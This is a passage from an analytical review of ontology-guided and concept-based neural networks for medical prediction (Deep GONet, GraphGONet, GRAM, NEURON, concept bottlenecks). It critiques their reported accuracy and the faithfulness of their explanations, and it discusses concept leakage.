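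The reported AUCs are further apart, at 0.916 for Deep GONet and 0.986 for the plain network, but they were probably calculated differently. Deep GONet found 94.3% of the cancers, and 94.3% of the samples it labelled as cancer were cancer. The test set had 2,950 cancerous and 1,512 healthy samples, so Deep GONet must have recognised about 88.9% of the healthy ones. The mean of 94.3% and 88.9%, called balanced accuracy, is 91.6%, which matches its reported AUC. Balanced accuracy is also the AUC one gets from yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. The plain network's balanced accuracy is 0.951, well below its reported AUC, which suggests that its AUC was calculated from probabilities. The fair comparison is therefore between balanced accuracies of 0.916 and 0.951, which puts Deep GONet behind by half as much as the published AUCs do.

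### Are the unsupported links necessary?

At $\alpha$ = 10, the unsupported weights were nearly zero and accuracy fell to 0.66. Always predicting cancer would have done equally well, since 66% of the samples were cancer. Bourgeais and colleagues took the drop to mean that accurate prediction requires some links from outside GO.

Another possible explanation is that training failed to use the supported links, which were still present and unpenalised. At $\alpha$ = 0.1, some of the ten networks reached about 0.9 while others never learned anything, although they differed only in their random start. Missing biological information would have held back all ten, because they had the same data, layers and penalty.

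The training set-up was also poorly suited to a sparse network. Deep GONet used He initialisation, which makes a unit's starting weights smaller the more inputs it has. A unit in the second hidden layer has 1,574 inputs, so its weights start at about 0.04. If the penalty then removes the unsupported links, each unit keeps just over one input on average, and that input's weight is still tiny. Five such layers would pass on roughly a millionth of the original signal. On the microarray data, the team also used dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training to prevent memorisation. With 60% of the units off, any single route through all six hidden layers is open about 0.4% of the time. A fully connected network has millions of other routes, but a network reduced to GO's links may have only a few. Nobody has reported testing these two explanations on Deep GONet, so they remain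 guesses.

Networks with only ontology links can be trained, as DrugCell and P-NET show. The most direct evidence comes from the same laboratory. In *GraphGONet*, Bourgeais, Zehraoui and Hanczar describe a successor to Deep GONet that uses only GO's links between genes and terms and among terms. They dropped the unannotated probes, leaving 36,834 of the original 54,675 inputs. On the same microarray data, the network reached an accuracy of 0.945, equal to Deep GONet's best result, which was obtained with hardly any penalty.

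GraphGONet differs from Deep GONet in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links. GraphGONet connects genes to terms at every level, whereas Deep GONet's supported links from the probes lead only to level 7, and a gene annotated solely to a higher term has to use an unsupported link. Some of the unsupported links that Deep GONet needed may therefore have compensated for GO links that its design left out. A third of the probes were dispensable for this dataset, which weakens the main argument for a penalty. The argument may hold elsewhere, since GenNet's pathway layers lost a lot of accuracy on some traits, which its developers attributed to missing annotations.

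### How GraphGONet uses the hierarchy

GraphGONet has no penalty on unsupported links because it has none to penalise. Its 10,663 terms span 19 levels, and each has a single unit. According to Bourgeais, the activation of the unit for term $v$ is

$$h_v = \tanh\big(w_G\, g_v + w_N\, \bar{h}_v\big)$$

Here $g_v$ is a weighted sum of the activities of the genes annotated to the term, and $\bar{h}_v$ is the average activation of its child terms. A term without children uses only its genes. Suppose $g_v$ is 0.8 for "DNA repair", and its two child terms have activations of 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4. With $w_G$ = 1 and $w_N$ = 0.5, the unit computes tanh(0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = tanh(1), or about 0.76.

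Every term has its own weights for its genes, but all terms share the same $w_G$ and $w_N$. These two numbers replace the 4.1 million weights between Deep GONet's hidden layers, and the whole microarray network has 291,859 parameters. However, the network can't learn to weight one child of a term more than another, because the parent receives only the average of its children.

The next step selects the terms for the explanation. For each patient, the network keeps a fixed share of the terms, those with activations furthest from zero, and sets the other activations to zero. The output is a weighted sum of the remaining activations, plus a bias. A term's importance score is its activation times its weight, so the scores and the bias add up exactly to the output. The scores therefore describe this last step faithfully, but they do not show how the network computed each activation or whether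 the activation represents the term it is named after.

Accuracy was 0.945 with 10% of the terms and 0.937 with all of them. With 0.05%, or six terms per patient, it was still 0.919. A single term per patient gave 0.744, which is better than always answering "cancer". Selecting terms therefore reduces accuracy only slightly until the list is very short, and a doctor can reasonably read a list of ten terms.

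Bourgeais also trained networks with randomly chosen terms. On the microarray data, these generally did worse than networks that used the most active terms. On the TCGA data, however, a random selection of between 1% and 50% of the terms predicted just as well. Many different sets of terms evidently contain enough information to recognise these cancers, so a doctor can't assume that the processes behind a prediction were especially informative.

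### What the explanations look like

Bourgeais and colleagues explained Deep GONet's results at three scales: cancer in general, breast cancer, and one patient.

For cancer in general, the team grouped the correctly recognised tumours by the activations in each hidden layer. In the first layer, tumours from the same tissue tended to group together, especially those from bone, blood and lymph nodes. This pattern faded by the third layer, and from the fourth onwards the groups mixed many tissues. The team concluded that the specific GO terms near the bottom detect features of particular tissues and the general terms near the top detect a signature shared by all cancers. The activations support such a change, but as the paper notes, deep networks are known to extract specific patterns in their early layers and generic ones later. An unlabelled network might well show the same grouping, so the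 grouping is weak evidence for the GO labels.

For breast cancer, the team averaged the LRP scores over the patients and listed the top five terms in each of the six layers. The two highest in the first layer were "protein transport" and "protein phosphorylation". Terms lower on the lists included response to histamine, intracellular signal transduction and regulation of cell proliferation. The team then searched the literature for connections between the listed terms and cancer, and they discuss 13 of the 30.

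Uncontrolled proliferation is relevant to breast cancer, but "regulation of cellular process", another term they discuss, fits nearly any disease. The team knew the terms before they looked for supporting papers, and there is so much cancer research that a random list of 30 terms would probably also produce some matches. They didn't test such a list for comparison, so it is hard to say how strong the evidence from the 13 matches is.

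The individual explanation is for a breast cancer patient whose probability of cancer Deep GONet put at 99%. The highlighted terms included "positive regulation of cell migration", which the authors link to tumour spread, and "protein kinase A signaling". The relevant terms in the upper three layers were the same as for breast cancer as a whole, so anything specific to this patient appears in the lower three.

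As a check, the authors report that fewer than 1% of the healthy samples had higher scores for these units, and they take this as confirmation that the units extract patterns characteristic of cancer. Much of that difference arises because LRP distributes the network's output score, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 99% and negative for any sample the network classifies as healthy. When the units' scores have to add up to a negative number, most of them will tend to be lower, regardless of how the units are labelled.

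GraphGONet's explanations are shorter. For one patient it correctly classified as having cancer, Bourgeais lists 11 terms, all with positive scores. Apoptosis, the process by which damaged cells kill themselves, scored highest, and a term for promoting apoptosis came fifth. Tumour cells often escape apoptosis, so the explanation is plausible.

Another term, "negative regulation of transcription by RNA polymerase II", scored 0.86 for this patient and −0.86 for a healthy one. It describes the repression of genes in general, so a reader can learn little about cancer from its name. A negative score also does not show that the process was switched off. Bourgeais leaves a biologist to work out what the sign means. This is a serious gap for a physician at the bedside, because the explanation identifies a process without showing whether the patient has too much or too little of it.

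### Penalties on whole groups of genes

A penalty can also decide which named units a network keeps. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *A biological network-based regularized artificial neural network model for robust phenotype prediction*, took this approach with STRING, a database of interactions among proteins and genes. STRING is a knowledge graph rather than an ontology. Each hidden unit of their network stands for a regulator, such as a protein that turns genes up or down, and receives input only from the genes that STRING links to it. The wiring is therefore fixed from the start. The penalty acts on top of it:

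$$g = \lambda \Big[\, m\,\|W^{(1)}\|_2 + (1-m) \sum_i \sqrt{\rho_i}\; |w_i| \,\Big]$$

The first part shrinks $W^{(1)}$, the weights between the genes and the regulators. The second part applies an L1 penalty to $w_i$, the weight from regulator $i$ to the output, and multiplies that penalty by the square root of $\rho_i$, the number of genes linked to that regulator. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall strength, and $m$ sets the balance between the two parts.

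L1 can push a weight to exactly zero, which removes a regulator and its whole group of genes. A gene that belongs to several groups can still act through the others. The square root penalises large groups more heavily. With an output weight of 0.2, a regulator of 100 genes adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the sum, while a regulator of 4 genes adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Like P-NET's correction for degree, this offsets the advantage of units with many links.

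The penalty in Deep GONet discourages links that are not in the Gene Ontology, which helps preserve the meaning of the units' names. Kang and colleagues used their penalty to reduce the number of names a reader has to consider, and relied on fixed connections to control which genes reach a unit.

They tested the model on two clinical questions, using two independent studies for each: whether a patient rejects a transplanted kidney, and whether ulcerative colitis responds to the drug infliximab. The kidney studies had 97 and 282 samples, and the colitis studies had only 24 and 22 patients. The model matched or beat its competitors in every comparison, including a logistic regression that penalised the same groups of genes. When the team trained the model on one study and tested it on the other, a more realistic test of how it would perform in a hospital, balanced accuracy fell by an average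 of about 16% compared with tests within a single study.

The mixture of penalties also had higher average accuracy than four alternatives in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of a study's data for testing. Kang and colleagues removed each penalty in turn, used L1 for both layers, and used L2 for both layers. However, there were so few colitis patients that a handful of changed predictions could change the ranking.

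An unpenalised, fully connected network did no better than chance in these tests. This doesn't show that biological knowledge made the difference, because a penalty that uses no such knowledge can also improve a network trained on a small dataset. For example, *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test on 64 leukaemia and healthy blood-forming cell samples with about 22,000 gene measurements each. The unpenalised network had an accuracy of 0.84, and penalties that used no ontology improved on it. Kang and colleagues also tried a better control, the same penalised model with shuffled gene links, and found it less accurate.

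The regulators that remained in the model after the penalty were not very specific to the disease. Kang and colleagues retrained the model on 100 random resamples of each dataset and counted how often each regulator was among the ten with the largest output weights. LRRK2, a protein that earlier studies had connected with both inflammatory bowel disease and kidney injury, was the most frequent overall. LRRK2 and several other regulators appeared in the results for both diseases, and Kang and colleagues suggest that they capture general immune activity. A doctor who saw LRRK2 in an explanation would learn that the immune system was involved, which doctors would already expect in either disease.

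### Penalties on what the network predicts

All of these penalties act on a network's weights, but a penalty can act on its predictions instead. *Correlation-Guided Flow Matching with Annealed Masking for Spatial Transcriptomics Generation* (2026) applies one to a model that generates maps of gene activity across a tissue. The penalty uses a graph that links genes with related activity. If two linked genes receive very different predictions, relative to their usual levels, the loss increases, and it increases more when the link is strong. The penalty grows with the square of a small difference but only in proportion to a large one, so a single genuine exception doesn't dominate training. A second penalty uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the graph's links, to discourage predictions that vary sharply between neighbouring genes across the whole graph.

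In 2022, Bourgeais suggested a Laplacian penalty for Deep GONet to use more of GO's structure. Deep GONet's own penalty applies to each link separately and does not depend on how far apart two terms are. It penalises a link from "mismatch repair" to a closely related repair process as much as an equally strong link to fatty acid metabolism. A penalty based on the graph could be smaller for the first link.

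The 2026 model generates data and makes no diagnosis, so its results don't show whether such a penalty would improve a clinical explanation. Its design does show that a penalty on outputs can make the predictions for related genes agree without constraining what any hidden unit computes, so it provides no names for the units. Other penalties act on named quantities inside a model, including some built on hierarchies of diagnosis codes and some that push units to represent concepts in medical images.

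## How are medical code hierarchies used in models of patient records?

A patient's record contains only the codes that someone entered. *GRAM* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) used the records of 258,555 patients of the Palo Alto Medical Foundation. These records contain 10,437 different diagnosis codes, but an average visit has only two. If a network receives a 1 or a 0 for every code, an average visit is represented by about two ones and more than 10,000 zeros. Many codes occur in so few patients that the network can hardly learn what they mean for a patient's future health.

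Each medical code is already an ontology term. A microarray probe needs an annotation to connect it to a biological process, but a code for viral pneumonia already has a place in the hierarchy, under pneumonia and, above that, respiratory disease. Models of patient records use the hierarchy mainly to share data among related codes, so that what a network learns from a common kind of pneumonia also informs how it handles a rare one. The models differ a great deal in how much they explain.

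### A penalty that links related diagnoses

Che (2018), in *Deep learning models for temporal data in health care*, describes a method from the 2015 paper *Deep Computational Phenotyping*. The network reads measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure from a paediatric intensive care unit and predicts the patient's diagnoses. The ICD codes are therefore the network's outputs, and each has its own list of weights from the last hidden layer. The method adds a graph Laplacian penalty to the training loss:

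$$\frac{\rho}{2} \sum_{k<k'} A_{kk'}\, \|\beta_k - \beta_{k'}\|_2^2$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the list of weights for diagnosis $k$, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. $A_{kk'}$ is 1 if ICD-9, an older edition of the ICD, places diagnoses $k$ and $k'$ in the same category, and 0 otherwise. The penalty shrinks the difference between the weights of diagnoses in the same category, whereas Deep GONet's penalty shrinks individual weights towards zero.

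Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, and the weights are (0.9, 0.2) for viral pneumonia and (0.5, 0.2) for pneumococcal pneumonia. They differ by 0.4 in one position, so with $\rho$ = 1 the penalty is 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. One training step with a step size of 0.1 moves 0.9 to 0.86 and 0.5 to 0.54 through the penalty. The cross-entropy counteracts this movement if it makes the predictions worse. This effect is weaker for a rare diagnosis because few patients have it, so its weights should end up closer to those of its common relatives.

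Che tested the penalty on 86 diagnoses and diagnosis categories. The average AUC for a whole stay was 0.725 without the penalty and 0.732 with it, a difference about as large as the reported margin of error. For the broad categories alone, the AUC fell from 0.695 to 0.690. Some labels applied to fewer than 0.1% of cases, and Che suspects that making equally rare diagnoses resemble one another led the network to predict hardly any of them.

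Che also built a graph from patient data, setting $A_{kk'}$ to the share of patients who had both diagnoses. This graph links conditions that often occur together even when ICD-9 files them under different parts of the body. It had the highest AUC in this test, 0.735. Its lead over the ICD-9 graph was tiny, but the test gave no sign that the curated hierarchy contained information the patient data lacked.

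The penalty does not name the hidden units, although researchers can look for units that match ICD labels after training. It also affects any explanation of the outputs, because two diagnoses with similar weights draw on the same hidden units and so will have similar explanations. A physician might take the similarity as a discovery about the two diseases, when the penalty partly caused it.

### How GRAM represents a code

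GRAM, short for graph-based attention model, applies the hierarchy to the inputs. Each code and each of its ancestors has a basic vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The network doesn't use a code's basic vector directly. It uses a weighted average of the vectors of the code and its ancestors:

$$g_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, e_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp f(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{A}(i)} \exp f(e_i, e_k)}$$

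The set $\mathcal{A}(i)$ contains code $i$ and its ancestors, $e_j$ is a basic vector, and $g_i$ is the final vector for code $i$. The function $f$ is a small neural network that scores each pair of a code and an ancestor. The second formula turns these scores into attention weights, $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1.

Choi and colleagues show the attention weights for several codes, including "other pneumothorax", a rare form of collapsed lung, and "unspecified essential hypertension", a very common diagnosis. The example below follows the pattern they found but uses invented numbers and only two ancestors per code. For simplicity, both codes have the same basic vectors: (1, 0) for the code, (0.6, 0.4) for its parent, and (0.2, 0.8) for the broad category at the top.

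For pneumothorax, let the scores be 0 for the code, 1 for the parent and 2 for the top category. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The final vector is

$$0.09\,(1,\,0) + 0.24\,(0.6,\,0.4) + 0.67\,(0.2,\,0.8) \approx (0.37,\, 0.63)$$

If the scores for hypertension are 3, 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the final vector is about (0.92, 0.08). This vector comes mostly from hypertension's own vector, whereas the network treats pneumothorax largely as a generic respiratory disease.

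The formula has no term for how common a code is, but the pattern can still arise in training. A code's basic vector changes only when the code appears in a record, while an ancestor's vector changes whenever any of its descendants appears. A rare code's basic vector therefore stays close to its starting value, and the network predicts better by relying on the ancestors.

The number of siblings seems to matter too. For a jaw-joint disorder that was also rare but had 139 siblings, the model put more attention on the immediate parent, which had plenty of data from its other children. The attention weights were similar for a flu vaccination code, which was frequent and had 103 siblings. Choi and colleagues have a sensible explanation for each case, but they chose the four codes as representative and explained them afterwards. A plot of attention against frequency for all 5,689 codes in that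 dataset would have been stronger evidence.

### Does GRAM help with rare diseases?

GRAM represents a visit by adding the final vectors of its codes and applying the hyperbolic tangent to the sum. A recurrent neural network then reads the visits in order, carrying a summary from each one to the next, and makes the prediction.

One task was to predict the diagnoses at the next visit for 7,499 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Choi and colleagues sorted the diagnoses by how often they occurred in the training data and counted how often the correct one was among a model's top 20 guesses:

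| Model | Rarest fifth | Second-rarest fifth | Most common fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without a hierarchy | 4.5% | 7.3% | 62.4% |
| Same network, each code replaced by its parent | 5.8% | 13.3% | 63.9% |
| GRAM | 5.6% | 10.2% | 63.6% |
| GRAM+ | 6.7% | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| GRAM with randomly assigned ancestors | 3.3% | 7.1% | 44.9% |

GRAM+ differs from GRAM only in its starting vectors, which are random in GRAM. GRAM+ adds every code's ancestors to each visit, counts how often terms occur together, and chooses starting vectors that reflect these counts.

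The 10% gain the paper reports for rare diseases is a rise from 7.3% to 17.9% in the second-rarest fifth. In the rarest fifth, the gain is only about two percentage points, and every model misses more than nine diagnoses in ten. Most of the 10% gain depends on the starting vectors, since attention alone raises the figure only from 7.3% to 10.2%. On the Palo Alto data, where the team counted the top five guesses, GRAM found 0.4% of the rarest diagnoses, compared with 0.8% for the plain network and 1.5% for GRAM+.

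Replacing each code with its parent, a much simpler way to use a hierarchy, beat GRAM+ on the two most common fifths of diagnoses in MIMIC-III and the three most common fifths in the Palo Alto data. A hospital that mainly needs to predict common diagnoses would gain little from GRAM's added complexity.

The randomised control, a version of GRAM with random ancestors, did worse than GRAM throughout the MIMIC-III results, so the correct links matter to this design. But it also did worse than the plain network, because wrong ancestors mix unrelated diseases together. The gap between GRAM and the control therefore overstates what medical knowledge adds, and comparing GRAM with the plain network gives a fairer estimate.

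Choi and colleagues also tested GRAM on predicting heart failure, using records from 3,408 patients who developed it and about 27,000 who did not. With all the training data, GRAM had an AUC of 0.845, compared with 0.831 for the plain network. With only 30% of the data, GRAM reached 0.834. Needing less data is useful for a hospital with few records, and is probably the best argument for the method.

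Later work extends the idea to several vocabularies at once. *Multi-Ontology Integration with Dual-Axis Propagation for Medical Concept Representation* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues) points out that most earlier models use a single ontology, or use separate ontologies for diseases, drugs and procedures without connecting them. Such models miss relationships such as those between a disease and the drugs that treat it.

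### What GRAM's attention weights explain

The attention weights show how GRAM builds the vector for a code, but not why it flagged a patient. The formula for $\alpha_{ij}$ contains only the vectors of a code and its ancestors, so after training, a code has the same attention weights in every patient's record. If two patients have both had a pneumothorax and GRAM flags only one for heart failure, their attention weights for that code are identical. The difference in predictions comes from their other codes, the order of their visits, and what the recurrent network does with them. Explaining it requires an importance score for each code, which GRAM's attention does not provide.

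Choi and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence that GRAM is interpretable. They plotted 2,000 diseases by their final vectors, and diseases from the same category clustered much more closely than they did with the plain network. But GRAM builds the vectors of related codes partly from the same ancestors, so these vectors will tend to be similar whatever the network has learned about the diseases, and the plot mostly confirms that GRAM used the hierarchy to build them.

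### The dispute over attention as explanation

Many language models also use attention, usually to weight the words of a text, and researchers often presented these weights as a measure of how important each word was to the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on a range of language tasks and found that the weights frequently did not correlate with gradient-based importance scores. They also found very different weights that produced equivalent predictions. If a model would give the same answer while attending to other words, it is hard to argue that the original words were the reason for it.

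Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention with equal weights to see whether attention matters for the task. The second retrains the model from different random starts to see how much attention normally varies. The third places frozen attention weights from a trained model in a separate diagnostic model, and the fourth trains a complete model to make similar predictions with different attention. They found alternative attention weights that reproduced the predictions, but these performed poorly in the diagnostic model. The learned weights therefore seem to contain information that the alternatives lack, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the earlier work had not ruled out attention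 as an explanation.

*Attention is not not Explanation* shows that attention can be informative, which is a weaker claim than that it is faithful. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone would use attention to rank inputs faithfully when other methods, such as gradient-based scores and LRP, are designed for that purpose. This objection seems right for a clinical model, where the usual question is which entries in the record raised the risk. The usefulness of attention to people is also in doubt. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments with human participants only on tasks where attention agreed with importance scores, and still rejected it as a way to increase trust and reliance. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, suggests that the debate is unlikely to end soon.

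GRAM's attention covers ancestors rather than words, but Jain and Wallace's objection about alternative weights applies to it as well. In the example, pneumothorax has the final vector (0.37, 0.63), and two-thirds of the attention goes to the top category. Now give all three terms equal weights of 1/3 and change the code's own basic vector from (1, 0) to (0.31, 0.69). The final vector is again

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.31,\,0.69) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.6,\,0.4) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.2,\,0.8) = (0.37,\, 0.63)$$

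No other code uses this basic vector, so if the remaining codes keep their final vectors, every prediction stays the same. But GRAM seems to represent the disease as a generic respiratory problem under the first set of weights, and to use all three levels equally under the second. Because both sets give the same predictions, we can't tell from the predictions which weights are right, a problem called nonidentifiability.

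The scoring function $f$ restricts which combinations training can reach, so the example proves only that the problem is possible. Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests, neither of which Choi and colleagues report, would show how serious it is in practice. The first is to train GRAM with equal attention weights and see whether accuracy falls. The second is to train it several times and see whether the model always relies on the top category for pneumothorax.

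### NEURON

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) combines SNOMED CT with a large language model that writes prose explanations. It predicts which intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The data come from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III, and cover 13,659 patient stays, of which 2,103 ended in death.

The baseline models use 18 measurements from the first 24 hours, such as age, urine output and blood pressure. NEURON adds two kinds of SNOMED CT features. For the first, it computes a vector for each term from the term's position in the "is a" graph, then averages the vectors of the patient's terms into 32 numbers, giving distinctive terms more weight. For the second, it counts how many of the patient's terms fall under certain broad categories.

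Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested four types of model. Adding SNOMED CT features raised the AUC of each by 0.02 to 0.04, and all four improvements were statistically significant. The AUC of the best model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, rose from 0.73 to 0.77. At the cut-off they used, however, XGBoost identified fewer of the deaths with the features (18%) than without them (20%).

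It isn't clear that the hierarchy caused the improvement. The SNOMED CT features also give the model the patient's diagnoses, which the 18 measurements don't include. Comparing these features with the same codes entered as ones and zeros, without the hierarchy, would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't do this. Timing is another concern because hospitals usually finalise diagnosis codes at discharge. If NEURON's terms come from that list, some may describe complications that arose after the first day.

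NEURON's explanation starts with SHAP scores for the features. NEURON merges the 32 averaged numbers into a single item because they have no individual names. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers help with prediction but do not make the narrative clearer. The category counts have names, so the explanation can show their part of SNOMED CT's contribution to the prediction in readable form, but not the part that comes from the averaged numbers.

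The language model then receives the most important features, the patient's values with clinical thresholds, SNOMED CT terms, general medical knowledge and the patient's notes. It uses these to write a structured report that ends with an overall interpretation. In the published example, the text attributes a low oxygen level to probable fluid in the lungs and recommends closer monitoring of the kidneys. A doctor may find this helpful, but the prediction model never inferred fluid in the lungs. The report's final paragraph mixes reasons for the risk score with general statements about the patient, which can be true even if they had no effect on the score.

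To evaluate the narratives, the team had a second language model rate them from 0 to 1 and compared the ratings with those for a plain text version of the SHAP scores:

| Quality | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The paper emphasises the average, but the narratives gained almost nothing in faithfulness. They were more plausible and easier to use, so it matters more that they are correct. The ratings come from 30 repetitions with the patient's data held fixed, so their margins of error are a poor guide to how the narratives would vary between patients.

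Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that, despite strict instructions, the language model added information that was in none of its sources. In some runs, a smaller model wrote that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the record showed neither. The narratives' usefulness scores came from another language model. No clinicians have evaluated the narratives yet, although the team plans a study with them.

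### CANON

CANON, a 2026 neural network, arranges a patient's features in a hierarchy of medical concepts chosen in advance. In *Utilizing Concept Ontologies for Designing Neural Network-Based Classifiers*, Szwed, Bazan and colleagues tested it on two small groups of patients. The first was 848 people with ANCA-associated vasculitis, an autoimmune inflammation of the blood vessels, described by 142 features. The second was 200 people examined for narrowed coronary arteries, described by 593 features.

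CANON had the highest average AUC in both groups, 0.943 and 0.948. It clearly beat a simple probabilistic classifier and three neural networks, two of them designed for tabular data. Its advantage over models built from decision trees, which are often the best choice for such data, was less clear. CANON was significantly better than random forest on the coronary data, by 0.124, but the other three comparisons with random forest and XGBoost were not significant. Each of the eight rounds tested only 25 of the 200 patients, so moderate differences would have been hard to detect.

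Szwed and colleagues also removed parts of the network to see which ones mattered. Grouping the features by concept improved prediction on the coronary task, the harder of the two. They kept a component called directional fusion for its role in interpretation, although it did not improve prediction.

This choice is defensible, since a component that makes a model easier to understand without reducing its accuracy is worth having. But the accuracy results do not support the explanation, because a network without directional fusion predicts just as well. The complete network may reach its predictions in the same way as that network, in which case directional fusion would give a readable account of a calculation that contributes little to the result. Alternatively, the complete network may rely heavily on directional fusion, while a network trained without it learns to predict equally well by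 other means. Distinguishing these possibilities would require changing the component's values inside the trained network and checking whether the predictions change as the explanation implies.

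## Can a hidden unit be trained to represent a named concept?

Wiring and penalties control which inputs reach a named unit but, unlike supervision, they don't compare the unit's output with anything a doctor has recorded about the patient. For example, if radiologists have marked which x-rays show a bone spur, researchers can train a unit to detect bone spurs and then check how often it is right on new x-rays.

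### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the whole prediction depend on such units. A concept bottleneck is a layer trained to predict named concepts, through which the final prediction must pass. One part of the network, $g$, turns the x-ray $x$ into concept values. Another part, $f$, turns those values into a diagnosis and never receives the x-ray itself. The joint loss trains both parts together:

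$$L = L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct diagnosis, $c_j$ is the recorded value of concept $j$, and $g_j(x)$ is the value its unit predicts. $L_Y$ and $L_{C_j}$ measure the errors in predicting the diagnosis and concept $j$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the network can use the concept units for whatever helps the diagnosis, while a large $\lambda$ gives priority to predicting the concepts correctly.

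Koh and colleagues also trained $g$ and $f$ separately in two ways. In sequential training, $g$ learns the concepts first, and $f$ then learns to diagnose from the outputs of $g$. In independent training, $f$ learns from the concept values the radiologists recorded and receives the outputs of $g$ only when the finished model is used.

Their medical task was to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis on a four-level scale, using 36,369 data points. Radiologists had graded ten concepts, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The joint bottleneck had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The task favoured the bottleneck because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the severity grade. In a second task, identifying bird species from 112 concepts such as wing colour, the joint bottleneck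 was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

The team also used a linear formula to predict the knee concepts from the ordinary network, which had only learned to grade severity. The typical error was 0.680, compared with 0.543 for the joint bottleneck's concept units. Supervision therefore made the concepts easier to find.

### Correcting a concept

A bottleneck lets a clinician change a concept and see how the diagnosis changes. Suppose $f$ calculates severity as 0.5 + 0.8 × narrowing + 0.6 × spurs, and the units output 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs. The severity is 0.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.5. A radiologist who recognises the "spur" as an artefact sets that value to 0, and the severity falls to 1.3. The rest of the network can't override this correction, because the concept values are the only input to $f$.

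The correction changes only the model's estimate of the knee's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help predict arthritis without causing it. Lowering the model's value for swelling would lower the predicted severity, but reducing a patient's swelling would not necessarily improve the arthritis.

In simulations, correcting a model's concept predictions has improved diagnosis by very different amounts. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck model for cancer images, trained with concept labels for 10% of the data. Replacing its wrong concept predictions with the true labels raised the AUC for diagnosis by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The simulation assumed that someone already knew which predictions were wrong, but a radiologist would have to find them and could also make mistakes.

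Concepts may depend on each other, so correcting only one can make it inconsistent with the others. *TRACE* (2026) presents a bottleneck that follows glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from one MRI scan to the next. The model predicts basic concepts such as tumour volume and calculates others from them. If a clinician corrects a volume, the model recalculates the percentage change and the indicators of progression and response.

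### How a correct unit can carry the diagnosis

A unit can predict its concept correctly and still carry other information. Suppose a unit named "nodule" outputs the probability that a patient has a nodule. In a group of patients who all have nodules, half of the nodules are cancer, and the unit outputs 0.61 for the benign ones and 0.64 for the cancers. Both values are above 0.5, so the unit is right for every patient, but the last digit encodes the outcome.

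The diagnosis layer can easily learn to decode this. If it computes the score 100 × (nodule − 0.625), the two values become −1.5 and 1.5, which correspond to cancer probabilities of 18% and 82%. An explanation would then give the nodule as the reason for the diagnosis, although every patient in the group has one.

The joint loss rewards this behaviour. Without the code, the layer can do no better than predict 50% for each patient, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. The code reduces this to 0.20. Outputting 0.61 instead of 0.64 for half the patients raises the average concept loss by only about 0.02, which at $\lambda$ = 1 is far less than the 0.49 reduction in cross-entropy.

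The code also makes corrections fail. A radiologist who confirms that a benign nodule is present would enter 1, the correct value, but the score would then become 100 × (1 − 0.625) = 37.5, and the model would predict cancer with near certainty.

This is leakage: information about the outcome that a concept unit carries beyond the concept it is named after. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another:

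$$I(\hat{C}_i;\, Y) > I(C_i;\, Y)$$

$\hat{C}_i$ is the unit's output, $C_i$ is the true concept and $Y$ is the outcome. In the example, everyone has a nodule, so the true concept carries no information about cancer, but the unit's output carries one bit. A unit can also leak information about other concepts, such as when the output of the "nodule" unit partly encodes calcification.

### Experiments that detect leakage

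The digits in the example are invented, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced the effect in real networks in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one unit to recognise a handwritten 4 and another to recognise a 5, using only images of other digits, so the correct answer for both was always "no". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two units' outputs. It should have been right half the time but was right 69% of the time.

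The concept units were trained before the odd-or-even task began, so training on that task can't have made them encode its answer. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a unit's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Different digits lie at different distances, and the second network can use these differences. Even randomly defined concepts leaked information in this way, and the leakage increased with the number of concepts.

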